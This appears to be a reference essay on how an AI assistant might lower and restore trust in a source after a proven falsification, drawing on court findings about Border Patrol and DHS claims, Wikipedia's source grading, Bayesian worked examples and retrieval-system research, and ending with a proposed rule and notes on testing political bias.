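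Their first point also applies to assistants, since a developer that downgrades an office should decide in advance what would restore that office's standing. But confining the evidence to one case would discard useful information. If a commander gives a false reason for using force in October, that is evidence about whether to believe the reason he gives in January.

In *Trump v. Cook*, a 2026 Supreme Court ruling on the president's power to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the justices need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”*, an article in the online journal Just Security, treats this as a signal to lower courts, though Justice Clarence Thomas argued that precedent requires courts to presume the president's reasons valid. The article's title may be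 too strong, because another Just Security article, *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*, notes that the Court has not explicitly addressed the presumption during Trump's second term.

### False in one thing, false in everything

An older rule, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), is much harsher on witnesses who lie. Harris (1980), in *Kinard v. United States*, traces it to a time when the common law barred convicted perjurers from testifying. Some American judges then ordered jurors to disregard everything from a witness who had deliberately lied about an important fact. By 1980 only Georgia still required this, while several other places let jurors decide.

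In *Kinard*, two store detectives described catching a man with stolen sheets. One testified that they had not discussed the case beforehand, and the other said they had. The defence wanted the judge to read jurors the optional version of the maxim, but the detectives' disagreement is poor evidence on whether the man took the sheets. The court upheld the man's conviction and told judges in the District of Columbia to stop using the instruction. Harris reasoned that the instruction adds nothing, since jurors can already disbelieve anyone, and that they may take it as a hint that the judge thinks a particular witness lied.

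New Jersey judges still decide whether to give the "false in one" instruction. New Jersey Courts' *False in One* (2013) applies to a witness who knowingly testified falsely about a material fact, with intent to deceive, and lets jurors believe some or none of the testimony. *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), an instruction proposed for Donald Trump's criminal trial in New York, also required an intentional falsehood about a material fact.

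In *Kadia v. Gonzales*, Posner (2007) called the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" discredited. An immigration judge had disbelieved an asylum seeker from Cameroon partly because he gave two different January dates for one arrest. The judge also suspected him of forging an affidavit because it
 and his own statement both misspelled "diehard" as "die heart", a spelling that is common in Cameroon. Posner ordered a new hearing because the immigration judge had questioned the man unfairly, and also faulted the judge for not separating material lies from innocent mistakes and harmless exaggerations. An assistant would make the same error if it treated a police department's wrong street name as a sign of dishonesty.

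Courts still sometimes apply the maxim. In *Li v. Holder* (2013), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let serious inconsistencies in an applicant's account of religious persecution count against a separate claim. It later ruled that the immigration appeals board could not apply the maxim when deciding whether to reopen a case, because the board cannot judge a witness's credibility at that stage. An assistant never hears the witness, which is a good reason for it to use the maxim sparingly.

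### The findings on Gregory Bovino

In autumn 2025, journalists, protesters and clergy sued over the force federal immigration agents had used against them in the Chicago area. Judge Sara Ellis ruled for them in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*. In her 233-page opinion, published on 20 November, she found the government's evidence "simply not credible" and singled out Border Patrol commander Gregory Bovino (Ellis, 2025).

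Bovino threw tear gas at a crowd on 23 October, and he and DHS said a rock had hit his helmet first. The plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him under oath over three days. On the first day he conceded that the rock had hit him after he threw the gas, but said another had nearly hit him beforehand. He kept to this through the second day, although the lawyers had video that showed no such rock. On the third day, 4 November, he conceded that nobody had thrown a rock at him before the first canister.

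Ellis wrote that Bovino had admitted he lied, but in the testimony she quotes, he used the word "mistaken". An honest mistake is hard to believe, though, because he had been there and repeated the claim after seeing the video. He also denied using force on a man he tackles in another video. This evidence discredits Bovino as a source on his own use of force. An assistant should report that he conceded his account was false, and attribute the word "lied" to Ellis.

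Agents besides Bovino, and DHS itself, also made unreliable claims. DHS publicised agents' report that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them, but body-camera footage shows agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside. DHS also captioned explosions in a video as protesters' fireworks, but other footage indicates they were the agents' flashbang grenades.

One body camera recorded an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report's narrative from a brief sentence and several images. A report written this way could include details that ChatGPT generated and no agent saw, and an assistant that cited the report as an official record might repeat them.

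Ellis limited her conclusion to the government's accounts of what happened at an ICE facility in Broadview and during law enforcement on the area's streets. She accepted that agents sometimes faced aggressive drivers, and that some protesters threw things after agents had used force.

Press Watch's *DHS’s pack of liars* (2025) went further and urged journalists to stop giving DHS statements any credibility. That advice applies the false-in-one maxim to a whole department and would have led reporters to reject Noem's accurate photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest two months later. The article also objected to reporting DHS statements without major caveats, which fits the findings much better.

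On the day Alex Pretti died, Bovino told reporters that Pretti appeared to want to do "maximum damage" and kill law enforcement officers, according to Joffe-Block and colleagues. Ellis's opinion was already public and concerned the same kind of claim, that a threat justified the use of force. An assistant that looked up Bovino's record that afternoon would have had good reason to wait for video before accepting his account.

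### The appeal

The plaintiffs moved to drop the case in December. The Chicago Tribune (2026) reported that they claimed victory because Bovino and his agents had left, but that the Seventh Circuit appeals court had already signalled doubts about Ellis's injunction. On 5 March 2026 that court cancelled the injunction by two votes to one, calling it overbroad because it effectively made one judge the supervisor of federal law enforcement in the city (*Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, 2026).

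The majority also questioned Ellis's approach to credibility. It wrote that she had found the government's witnesses "categorically not credible" and that this tilted all the testimony towards the plaintiffs. It did not decide whether her approach was an error, because the plaintiffs had dropped the case, but it warned future courts not to adopt her findings without more detailed analysis.

The majority's worry about a blanket finding is reasonable, but Ellis gave specific reasons for several witnesses and cited the video files and times. The law professor Jonathan Turley (2026) saw the ruling as a message to judges who exceed their authority. He is right about the injunction, since the majority openly told other judges to avoid similar ones. But the limits of a judge's power don't affect the question of when a rock hit Bovino. Judge Frank Easterbrook dissented because no party still wanted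 a ruling, although he shared some of the majority's concerns about the case.

An assistant that cites Ellis's findings should add that an appeals court cancelled her order without deciding whether her findings were right. It can still rely on Bovino's concessions and the videos, which do not depend on the order.

### Just Security's count

Ellis's opinion is one entry in Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025), a running list of court cases. In September 2025, the list included more than 35 cases in which judges distrusted the government's information or representations. That number rose to more than 60 by 20 November and reached 90 in March 2026.

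The list has no matching count for earlier administrations and no count of cases in which judges accepted the government's word, so it can't show how often this administration misleads courts or how unusual that is. The entries range widely in seriousness, from false sworn declarations to legal arguments that the government raised too late. One co-author previously worked in the White House communications office and at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, according to Just Security's biography. That is a reason to check the entries, which anyone can do because they concern public court cases.

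Party loyalty does not easily explain the judges' criticism. The study separately lists 68 cases in which judges found government actions arbitrary. At least 20 of those cases involve judges appointed by Republican presidents, including four judges appointed by Trump.

An assistant should not use the total of 90 to discount every federal statement. A ruling about layoffs at the Department of Education gives little reason to doubt DHS's account of a shooting. Earlier findings about DHS's descriptions of force are much more relevant.

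### Two accounts of the Marimar Martinez shooting

On 4 October 2025 Marimar Martinez, a 30-year-old teacher, followed Border Patrol agents through her Chicago neighbourhood, honking to warn people nearby. Her car and theirs made contact. As she drove away, agent Charles Exum fired five shots at her. She survived. In a letter to Noem, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy (2025) noted that DHS issued a statement justifying the shooting less than three hours after it happened. DHS alleged that Martinez had "rammed" the agents' vehicle.

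Exum acknowledged in court that Martinez had not rammed him, and prosecutors dropped all charges against her. But when NPR asked in January whether DHS would correct its statements, the department repeated that "domestic terrorists" had rammed agents and that Martinez had driven one of the vehicles.

Exum was there and had every reason to say that Martinez rammed him, so his testimony is much better evidence than the press release. It does not settle who swerved into whom. DHS also stressed that Martinez was armed, but her lawyer said evidence photographs show her handgun, which she was licensed to carry, in a holster at the bottom of her purse.

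Judge Georgia Alexakis said in January that the government had accused Martinez very publicly but had made no equal effort to publicise that it had abandoned the case. This imbalance also affects retrieval, because the press release is easy to find online, while the testimony may be in a transcript that an ordinary search misses. An assistant that finds an accusation in a press release should therefore search for the outcome of the criminal case before repeating the accusation.

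Sworn statements deserve separate weight because lying under oath is a crime, but an oath alone is weak protection against false claims. Bovino was under oath when he described a rock that nobody had thrown. Russell Hott, who had run ICE's Chicago field office, stated in written declarations that someone had ripped a beard off an agent's face and that protesters had broken a downspout. When questioned, he admitted that he had no proof about the beard and did not know whether a person had damaged the downspout.

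Exum, Bovino and Hott all conceded points once lawyers could question them. An assistant should therefore give more weight to testimony that opposing lawyers have tested than to a written declaration, and usually more to a declaration than to a press release. It should also check whether the person giving the account saw the event. Ellis rejected the declaration of another official, who had based much of it on agents' reports.

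### How Wikipedia grades sources

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of grades for sources they often argue about. An editor who doubts a source can raise it on a noticeboard, and a formal request for comment typically offers four options: generally reliable, additional considerations apply, generally unreliable, or deprecated. Editors judge the result by the strength of the arguments under Wikipedia's policies, not by counting votes. The list links to the discussions, so readers can check the reasons for a grade.

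Deprecation is the harshest of the four grades, and it generally prohibits editors from citing the source. The first source deprecated was the Daily Mail, in 2017, when editors decided it had a reputation for "flat-out fabrication". Wikipedia's deprecated sources page advises editors to avoid a deprecated source's images and quotations too, because the source could have manipulated them. AFP had a similar reason to examine Kensington Palace's photographs more closely.

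A deprecated source still has some uses. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/6* lets editors cite Occupy Democrats, a left-wing site, for its own opinions but not for facts. An assistant can treat a discredited office the same way, since its press release is still the best evidence of what the office claims.

Wikipedia editors can limit a source's grade to one topic. They grade Fox News's political coverage separately, and in March 2025 someone asked whether that grade applied to Fox-owned local television stations. An editor replied on the reliable sources noticeboard (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 472*, 2025) that it probably depended on how independent the station was. The grade would apply to a Fox News article that the station reposted, but not to the station's own reporting. An assistant could apply the same rule to a newspaper that reprints a police statement.

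Wikipedia editors can also raise a source's grade. In 2019 they deprecated the television channel 112 Ukraine along with a group of sites linked to Russian disinformation. Someone later pointed out that the discussion had never covered the channel specifically, according to Wikipedia's perennial sources list (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources/1*). Editors reconsidered the channel in 2020 and chose a milder grade, "generally unreliable". They were correcting their own mistake, so the case does not show how a source could regain trust by reporting better.

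Wikipedia's sourcing guideline warns that early reports of breaking news often contain serious errors, and suggests waiting a day or two before adding details. That wait would have kept the false brandishing claim about Pretti out of an article, or at least given editors time to see the videos.

The list mainly covers publishers, but it includes the Office of Cuba Broadcasting, a US government broadcaster. A single grade for DHS would be too broad, as Media Bias/Fact Check's score is, but a grade covering only its claims about the use of force would avoid this problem.

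Conservatives complain that Wikipedia's grading of sources favours the left. House Republicans opened an investigation into Wikipedia in August 2025. Editors have deprecated Breitbart News and Infowars, and Wikipedia's blacklist includes the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Blacklisting generally deals with spam, so it is not in itself a judgement about accuracy. Editors have also deprecated Occupy Democrats, and they advise attributing claims from the left-leaning magazine Salon.

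A few examples of left-wing and right-wing outlets cannot show whether Wikipedia editors apply one standard to both. Volunteers choose which outlets to discuss and whether to take part, so political bias could affect the results even if editors cited a policy in every argument. A test for bias would have to compare the grades of left-wing and right-wing outlets that have similar records of error and correction.

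### Applying these procedures to an assistant

A developer could store every downgrade as a short record of the source, the subject, the evidence and its current status. The record for Bovino would cover his claims about threats that preceded his use of force. It would cite his testimony of 4 November 2025 and note that an appeals court cancelled the related order in March 2026 without deciding whether Ellis's findings were correct. A model could use this record to identify which of his claims to check.

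The record should also include a condition for restoring trust. DHS could earn back some trust if independent video confirmed its first accounts of several shootings, or if it promptly corrected false ones. Officials reassigned Bovino in January, and Trump removed Noem hours before the appeals court ruled. These leadership changes are a reason to review the record, but correcting the claim about Martinez would be better evidence that the department had changed.

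An assistant cannot cross-examine anyone. The plaintiffs' lawyers needed three sessions and a video to get Bovino's final concession, which came 12 days after he threw the tear gas. Each side's lawyers also had a strong motive to find the other side's mistakes. A developer could have two models argue opposite sides, but neither model could make a witness answer a question. Someone who asks about a shooting an hour afterward also wants an answer before any cross-examination can take place, so the assistant should make clear that nobody has yet tested the official account.

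Neither institution puts a number on how much trust a source has lost. Ellis did not estimate how likely Bovino's next statement was to be true, and Wikipedia's editors do not attach a probability to the rating "generally unreliable".

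## How far one proven falsification should lower trust

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can quantify the loss of trust. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 75%, for example, is odds of 3 to 1.

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

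The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that a man did or did not fire a gun, so the odds are 1 to 1. A test finds residue on the hands of 80% of people who have fired a gun and 10% of people who have not. A positive result multiplies the odds by 8, which makes the probability that he fired about 89%. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

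The probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often honest and dishonest public offices falsify evidence.

### Counting true and false statements

The obvious way to track a source's reliability is to count its true and false statements. A police department with 19 true statements and one false one has been right 95% of the time. If reporters then prove that it doctored a photograph, and the forgery counts as a second false statement, the rate falls to about 90%. For a department with 199 true statements and one false one, the same forgery would lower the rate only from 99.5% to 99.0%.

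Counting a source's past errors is a reasonable way to predict honest mistakes. A police department that often gets early casualty figures wrong will probably keep doing so at about the same rate. But a doctored photograph is also evidence of how the department decides what to publish, and a simple count gives it no more weight than a misspelt name. A simple count also lumps different subjects together, though nineteen accurate notices about road closures are only weak evidence that the department will tell the truth when its officers shoot someone.

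### Careful and strategic sources

A better model allows for two types of source. A careful department falsifies one in 1,000 of its statements about its own conduct. A strategic department lies when it expects to gain, but it falsifies only one in ten because the truth usually suits it. The assistant starts with a 5% chance that the department is strategic, or odds of 1 to 19.

A proven falsification is 100 times as likely to come from a strategic department as from a careful one:

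1/19 × (0.1 ÷ 0.001) = 100/19

Those odds are a little over 5 to 1, so the chance that the department is strategic rises from 5% to about 84%. The chance that its next statement about its own conduct is a falsification rises from 0.6% to only 8.4%, because even a strategic department tells the truth nine times in ten.

For a claim that clears the department of blame, the change is much larger. Take "the man fired first", and suppose the two types would make that claim this often:

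| Type of department | If the man fired first | If he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 5% |
| Strategic | 95% | 80% |

The careful department's 5% allows for honest mistakes. Before the exposure, the assistant averages the two rows, giving the careful one a weight of 95%:

chance of the claim if true = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9025

chance of the claim if false = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0875

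The likelihood ratio is about 10, so an assistant that starts from even odds should be about 91% confident that the man fired first. After the exposure, the strategic row has a weight of 84%. The two chances become 0.94 and 0.68, so the ratio falls to about 1.4 and confidence to 58%.

The department's claim that the man fired first is now nearly worthless as evidence, but it isn't evidence that he didn't. A department that says whatever serves its interests would make the same claim if he had fired first. An assistant would also be making a mistake if it treated every denial from a discredited office as a confession.

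Losing trust in the department also changes what the assistant should conclude from other evidence. Suppose a bystander's video is 20 times as likely to look the way it does if the man did not fire first as if he did. An assistant that still trusted the department would put the chance that he fired first at 34%, because the department's account would offset much of the video evidence. Once the falsification is exposed, the assistant should put that chance at 6%.

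Admissions against interest remain almost as credible after a source has been discredited. Suppose the department announces that an officer fired first. A careful department would admit this 80% of the time if it were true, and say it by mistake 2% of the time if it were false. A strategic department would admit it only 20% of the time if it were true, and say it 1% of the time if it were false. If the assistant starts at even odds, the admission raises its confidence to 98% before the exposure and 96% after. Charles Exum's acknowledgement that Marimar Martinez had not rammed him is an example of such an admission. A department can still admit a small fault to draw attention away from a larger one, so the admission is evidence only for the fact it concedes.

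People already make roughly this adjustment. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people judged scientific findings less credible after learning that they were privately funded. It also cites recent work suggesting that a Bayesian model best describes how people allow for an adviser's motives.

### Changing the assumptions

The result depends on the starting figures. The last two columns of this table give the assistant's confidence that the man fired first.

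| Starting chance that the department is strategic | How many times as often a strategic department falsifies | Chance that it is strategic after exposure | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 94% | 68% |
| 5% | 100 | 84% | 91% | 58% |
| 20% | 100 | 96% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 10 | 34% | 91% | 75% |

The claim loses much of its weight in every row. But the difference between 55% and 75% is too large for an assistant to quote such figures to users as if someone had measured them. The figures are useful for deciding what the assistant should do, and in all four cases it should attribute the claim to the department and look for other evidence.

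How the falsification was discovered matters even more. The 84% figure applies if somebody checked one statement and found it forged. If critics instead searched 1,000 statements for a single forgery to publicise, they would have a 63% chance of finding one from a careful department and would almost certainly find one from a strategic department, which would have forged about a hundred. If the assistant knows only that the search found a forgery, it should raise the chance that the department is strategic from 5% to about 8%. An assistant that counted exposed forgeries without considering how many statements had been checked would distrust large departments simply for publishing a lot.

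An unproved accusation should lower trust even less. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes Jeffrey conditionalisation, a method for evidence that is itself uncertain. It averages the result if the evidence is true and the result if it is false, weighted by how likely each case is. If an accusation of forgery has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that the department is strategic rises from 5% to about 12%. In practice it would be safer to leave unproved accusations out of the record. Anyone can make them, and an assistant that mistook copies of one accusation for new ones would lower its trust with each copy.

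### Other subjects and other offices

A proven falsification should lower trust only in claims that careful and strategic departments would report differently. If both would report the time of a shooting honestly, the likelihood ratio for that report is the same before and after the exposure. The assistant can keep accepting the time, the street and the traffic figures.

*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) separates expertise (the ability to give accurate information) from trustworthiness (the intention to give it). A forgery is evidence about trustworthiness. The department's ballistics laboratory is as skilled as it was before the forgery, so models should doubt its findings only to the extent that the people behind the forgery control what it publishes. An honest mistake is mostly evidence about expertise, so it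 should lower trust wherever the same skill is needed.

Some spillover to related offices is reasonable, and its size can be calculated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a second office follows the same policy on publishing as the first, perhaps because the same press team writes for both. Otherwise the exposure reveals nothing about it. The chance that the second office is strategic is then:

0.10 × 84% + 0.90 × 5% = about 13%

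Confidence in the second office's self-serving claims falls from 91% to 86%, which justifies a little more checking. If the chance of a shared policy were 50%, the second office would have a 44% chance of being strategic. A developer should estimate the chance of a shared policy from evidence of who wrote and approved the false statement. Being part of the same government is weak evidence of a shared policy, as the accurate photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong from Kristi Noem's department showed.

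Researchers have begun to test how far language models carry a source's record from one subject to another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a study that gave invented informants a record of accuracy, then had them offer either a natural or a spiritual explanation of the same event. There was no correct answer, so the study could measure how far trust carried over without counting any response as an error. The same design would work with a police force that had an excellent record on traffic figures and a poor one on shootings.

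The same reasoning applies to the press and to participants. If a newspaper reporter invents a quotation, an assistant should doubt that reporter's other quotations first and then the work of the editors who approved them, but not the Reuters stories that the newspaper reprints. If a bystander posts a staged video, the assistant should require independent confirmation of that person's other videos. Many bystanders have no track record, so the assistant has less reason to assume either honesty or dishonesty. It can still judge a recording by its contents and by whether other footage matches.

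### When several witnesses agree

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed a model of witnesses and scientific instruments that may be unreliable. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is either fully reliable or a "randomizer", whose reports have no connection with the truth. For a witness who reports directly on a claim, the model gives:

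belief after the report = h(r + a(1 − r)) ÷ (hr + a(1 − r))

Here h is the claim's starting probability, r is the chance that the witness is reliable, and a is the chance that an unreliable witness would make this report anyway.

A press office lies in a predictable direction, so a randomizer describes it poorly. Most of that difference can be captured by letting a, the probability that an unreliable source makes a claim whether or not it is true, vary from claim to claim. Suppose a discredited department has a 16% chance of being reliable, and the claim starts at 50%. An unreliable department would say "the man fired first" 90% of the time, so that statement raises belief only to 55%. It would say "our officer fired first" 1% of the time, so that statement raises belief to 95%. These figures are close to those from the two-type model, which uses different assumptions.

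Bovens and Hartmann also found that more favourable reports from one doubtful source can weaken a case. For example, a police department might be equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and if unreliable, it would make flattering claims 90% of the time whether or not they were true. To show that a shooting was justified, it reports two details, each with a 30% chance of being true if the shooting was justified and 10% if it was not. Belief that the shooting was justified rises from 50% to 55% after the first report, then falls to 52% after the second, because two unlikely details that both suit the department make it more likely that the department is unreliable. A long press release in which every detail favours the officers may therefore deserve less belief than a short one.

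Agreement between independent witnesses raises trust in each of them. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true, each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness would make the claim half the time. If one witness makes the claim, the assistant should lower its estimate of that witness's reliability to 38%, because the claim was unlikely. If a second independent witness makes the same claim, the estimate for the first rises to 53%, and after a third it reaches 61%. The chance that the claim is true rises from 30% to 56% after the first witness, 79% after the second and 92% after the third. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, because several people who have not spoken to each other are unlikely to invent the same strange story.

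Madsen and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Participants' trust in a source followed the same dip and recovery as further reports came in, then fell again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as training at the same poor school. Reports add even less evidence when they repeat a single original. A newspaper that reprints the police statement would carry the same words whether or not the man fired, so once the assistant has read the statement, each reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even forty reprints leave the odds unchanged.

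### Judging a source by what one already believes

In the three-witness example, the first witness lost trust for saying something unlikely, before anyone knew whether it was true. Merdes and colleagues call this expectation-based updating, as opposed to outcome-based updating, in which a source gains or loses trust only once the facts are known. Expectation-based updating is sometimes reasonable. For example, someone who hears a stranger claim that vaccines cause autism should trust the stranger less.

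Lowering trust in a source when it contradicts an assistant's expectations is risky, because those expectations come from training data that may be out of date or politically lopsided. With this approach, a model that expected Charlie Kirk to be alive would have trusted the officials who announced his death less on the next question. A model that rated one party as more honest would similarly trust the other party's officials less for disagreeing with it, and each disagreement would seem to confirm the original rating.

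Erik Olsson's model of source reliability allows for a source that is reliably wrong, so that its statements count as evidence for the opposite. Merdes and colleagues note that someone using the model can mistake an honest source for a liar of this kind. They also show that if someone updates belief and trust after each report, and uses the results as the starting point for the next, the conclusion can depend on the order of the reports. Two assistants that read the same articles in different orders could then disagree about whom to believe.

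An assistant can avoid both problems by storing the proven outcomes and recalculating from the beginning each time. Merdes and colleagues consider this unrealistic for people, who would have to remember every report they had ever heard, but it is easy for a database.

### Regaining trust

When the department makes a statement about its own conduct that it could have falsified, and checks prove the statement accurate, the odds that the department is strategic fall. In the two-type model, each such statement multiplies those odds by about 0.9. After 16 of them, the chance that the department is strategic falls from 84% to 50%, and after 45 it returns to the original 5%. If the checks would catch only half of all falsifications, the department would need about twice as many accurate statements. The order of the statements doesn't matter in this model, so nineteen accurate statements and one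 forgery give a 42% chance that the department is strategic, whether the forgery came first or last.

A discredited department's accurate statements should help restore trust only if they concern subjects someone might lie about. Accurate weather warnings, for example, should not count. Outsiders must also do the checking, because a department's finding that its own statements were accurate is another self-serving claim.

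A correction should restore much more trust than one accurate statement. Suppose a careful department would promptly correct a proven falsification 80% of the time and a strategic one 20% of the time. A correction then lowers the chance that the department is strategic from 84% to 57%, and it takes 31 accurate statements to complete the recovery. If the department instead defends the falsification, as the White House did with its altered arrest photograph, the chance should rise. It reaches 98% if a careful department would react that way 5% of the time and a strategic one 50% of the time. A correction that the department publishes before anyone exposes the falsification should count for more than one it makes after losing a lawsuit, because by then even a strategic department has little choice.

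When a department gets a new chief, the calculation is similar to the one for related offices. If there is a 50% chance that the new chief has kept the old policy, there is a 44% chance that the department is strategic on the day the chief takes over. Checking statements made under the new chief can then raise or lower that figure.

### Search systems that weight sources

Some experimental retrieval systems already weight sources differently, most simply by giving each type of source a fixed weight. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each page's relevance to the question by 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news and 0.40 for posts by users. They tested this on ten medical questions and 120 documents, including ten misleading texts they had planted. Relevant documents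 rose from 48% to 72% of the top five results. Planted texts fell only from 32% to 28%, and their share rose on two of the ten questions.

The weights make some sense in medicine, where a health agency usually knows more than an anonymous poster. After a police shooting, they would rank the best evidence too low. A bystander's post that matched the question perfectly would score 0.40, and a police page less than half as relevant would outrank it. The weights also depend on accurate labels. When the researchers gave planted documents more respectable labels, the system was worse at keeping them out.

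Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also let the weights change after each question, using the answer key as feedback. The weight for government rose from 0.90 to 0.995 over the ten questions. Under their formula, a relevant page adds 0.015 to the weight of its source type, and a misleading one subtracts 0.025. Two relevant government pages would therefore more than offset the penalty for a forged government photograph. Counting true and false statements has the same weakness. The small penalty would also apply to every government office, including those that had no part in the forgery, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

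Estimating each source's reliability separately is better. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without human fact-checkers. The system gives all sources equal weight at first and checks each one's answers to the same set of factual questions. It treats the answer with the most total weight as correct, raises the weight of sources that gave that answer, lowers the weight of those that did not, and repeats until the weights settle. For later questions, it uses the four most reliable sources with relevant information.

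In one test, two sources dated the return of a television series to November 2018 and one dated it to November 2017. A majority vote gave the wrong year, 2018. The system being tested correctly chose 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and of the third at 0.89.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on two unnamed politicians and an X account that posts breaking news, using Google News to check their claims. The table compares the system's estimates with the share of claims that fact-checkers had found true.

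| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Share found true | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% | 93.2% |
| X account | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% | 79.5% |

The estimates are very close. But the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, which picks claims that seem worth checking, so the 16.5% figure doesn't measure how much of everything Politician A says is true. An assistant that used it as a single weight would doubt Politician A's admissions and boasts equally. The system did worst on the X account because there were fewer other sources to check recent news against, and that shortage is most severe in the first hours after an event.

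More seriously, the method treats agreement as a sign of truth, which holds only if the sources reached their answers separately. Suppose three news sites copy the police statement and one bystander contradicts it. In the first round, the copied answer wins by three to one. On this single question, the formula Hwang and colleagues use would then give each news site a weight of 3 and the bystander, the only independent source, a weight of −1, so the bystander's account would count against the answer it supports. Schuster and colleagues found that language models already favour repeated text, and this method would add to that bias.

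Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could miss a reliable source that suddenly starts to publish falsehoods, because it estimates reliability in advance and needs periodic updates. They give a hacked account as an example. An official source that doctors a photograph for the first time would be another.

Other checking tools have the same weakness. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) compare each claim in a news summary with the original article, Wikipedia and the open web, and treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. That can catch a date the summariser invented, but an hour after a shooting all three sources might rest on one police statement. One of Liu and colleagues' measures of conflict between documents is the share that contradict a claim. If 39 reprints supported a claim and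 one bystander's account contradicted it, that share would be 2.5%, which looks like near-unanimity.

Grouping pages by origin before counting them would prevent much of the double counting of copied reports. A program could group pages by shared wording, agency credits and phrases such as "police said", then count each group as one source. It would miss some rewritten copies, so the assistant should treat any report of unclear origin as a possible copy.

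### Why the model should not do the arithmetic

A developer could state a source's reliability in the prompt and ask the model to allow for it, but small models do this badly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models four-choice questions with a hint from a source of stated accuracy r. Under Bayes' rule, the hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r/(1 − r). This factor is 1 when the source is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the factor about 360 times, but it increased about 4 times for a small Qwen model and 1.5 times for a small Gemma model.

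Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the source was supposedly never right. They also moved slightly towards it when the prompt attributed it to a malicious actor trying to mislead them. Explicit warnings not to trust a retrieved hint weakened its effect but did not remove it.

Those models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants, which may respond better. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, but the size of this effect differs a lot between models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted a source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source's stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%, while GPT-5.4's rate barely changed.

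When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to reason in a Bayesian way, weighting new evidence by the source's reliability, the models got better at favouring reliable outlets but also gave up correct answers more often. A safer design would have ordinary software keep the records, do the arithmetic, and give the model a plain instruction for each claim, such as "attribute this to the department and do not state it as fact". Developers would still need to test whether the model follows the instruction.

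### A proposed rule

The following rule is this reference's own proposal, not any developer's policy. It contains no probabilities because the illustrative figures are too uncertain to build into a product.

1. Treat a source as discredited only when evidence that others can check shows that it altered evidence or knowingly stated a falsehood. Record honest mistakes separately, and do not count accusations.
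2. Apply the lower trust to the office or person responsible, and to claims of the same kind that serve the same interest. Extend it to a related office only as far as the same people or procedures produced both offices' statements.
3. Attribute those claims, and do not state them as fact without evidence from a separate origin. Do not assume that the opposite is true.
4. Keep using the source for routine facts and for admissions against its own interest.
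5. Count origins, not pages. A reprint adds nothing to the original.
6. Restore trust gradually after a prompt correction, and after outside checks confirm claims that the source had a reason to falsify. Review the record when the leadership changes.
7. Apply the same standard to governments, news organisations and participants, whatever their politics.
8. When a past falsification affects an answer, tell the user about it in one sentence and name the evidence.

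Suppose a police department once cut the sound from a recording, and it now announces that a man fired at its officers at 12:04 on Mill Street. Under this rule, an assistant would give the time and place as the department reported them, but attribute the claim that he fired to the department. It would also mention the altered recording and search for footage or a witness who did not get the story from the police.

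## How to test for partisan tilt

The proposed rule applies one standard to all sources, whatever their politics, but nobody can tell from its wording whether a model follows it. A model could react more harshly to a forged photograph from a Republican sheriff than to one from a Democratic sheriff, and each answer would still look reasonable on its own. Someone could see the difference only by comparing the model's answers to a matched pair, meaning two questions identical except for one feature, such as the party in office. AI companies already test their models with political pairs, but those tests mainly measure how the models argue rather than which sources they believe.

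### Developers' tests of political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, including its own. A model scores lower on even-handedness if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

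Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. All the models except GPT-5 and Gemini ran with a system prompt, which can noticeably change a model's score.

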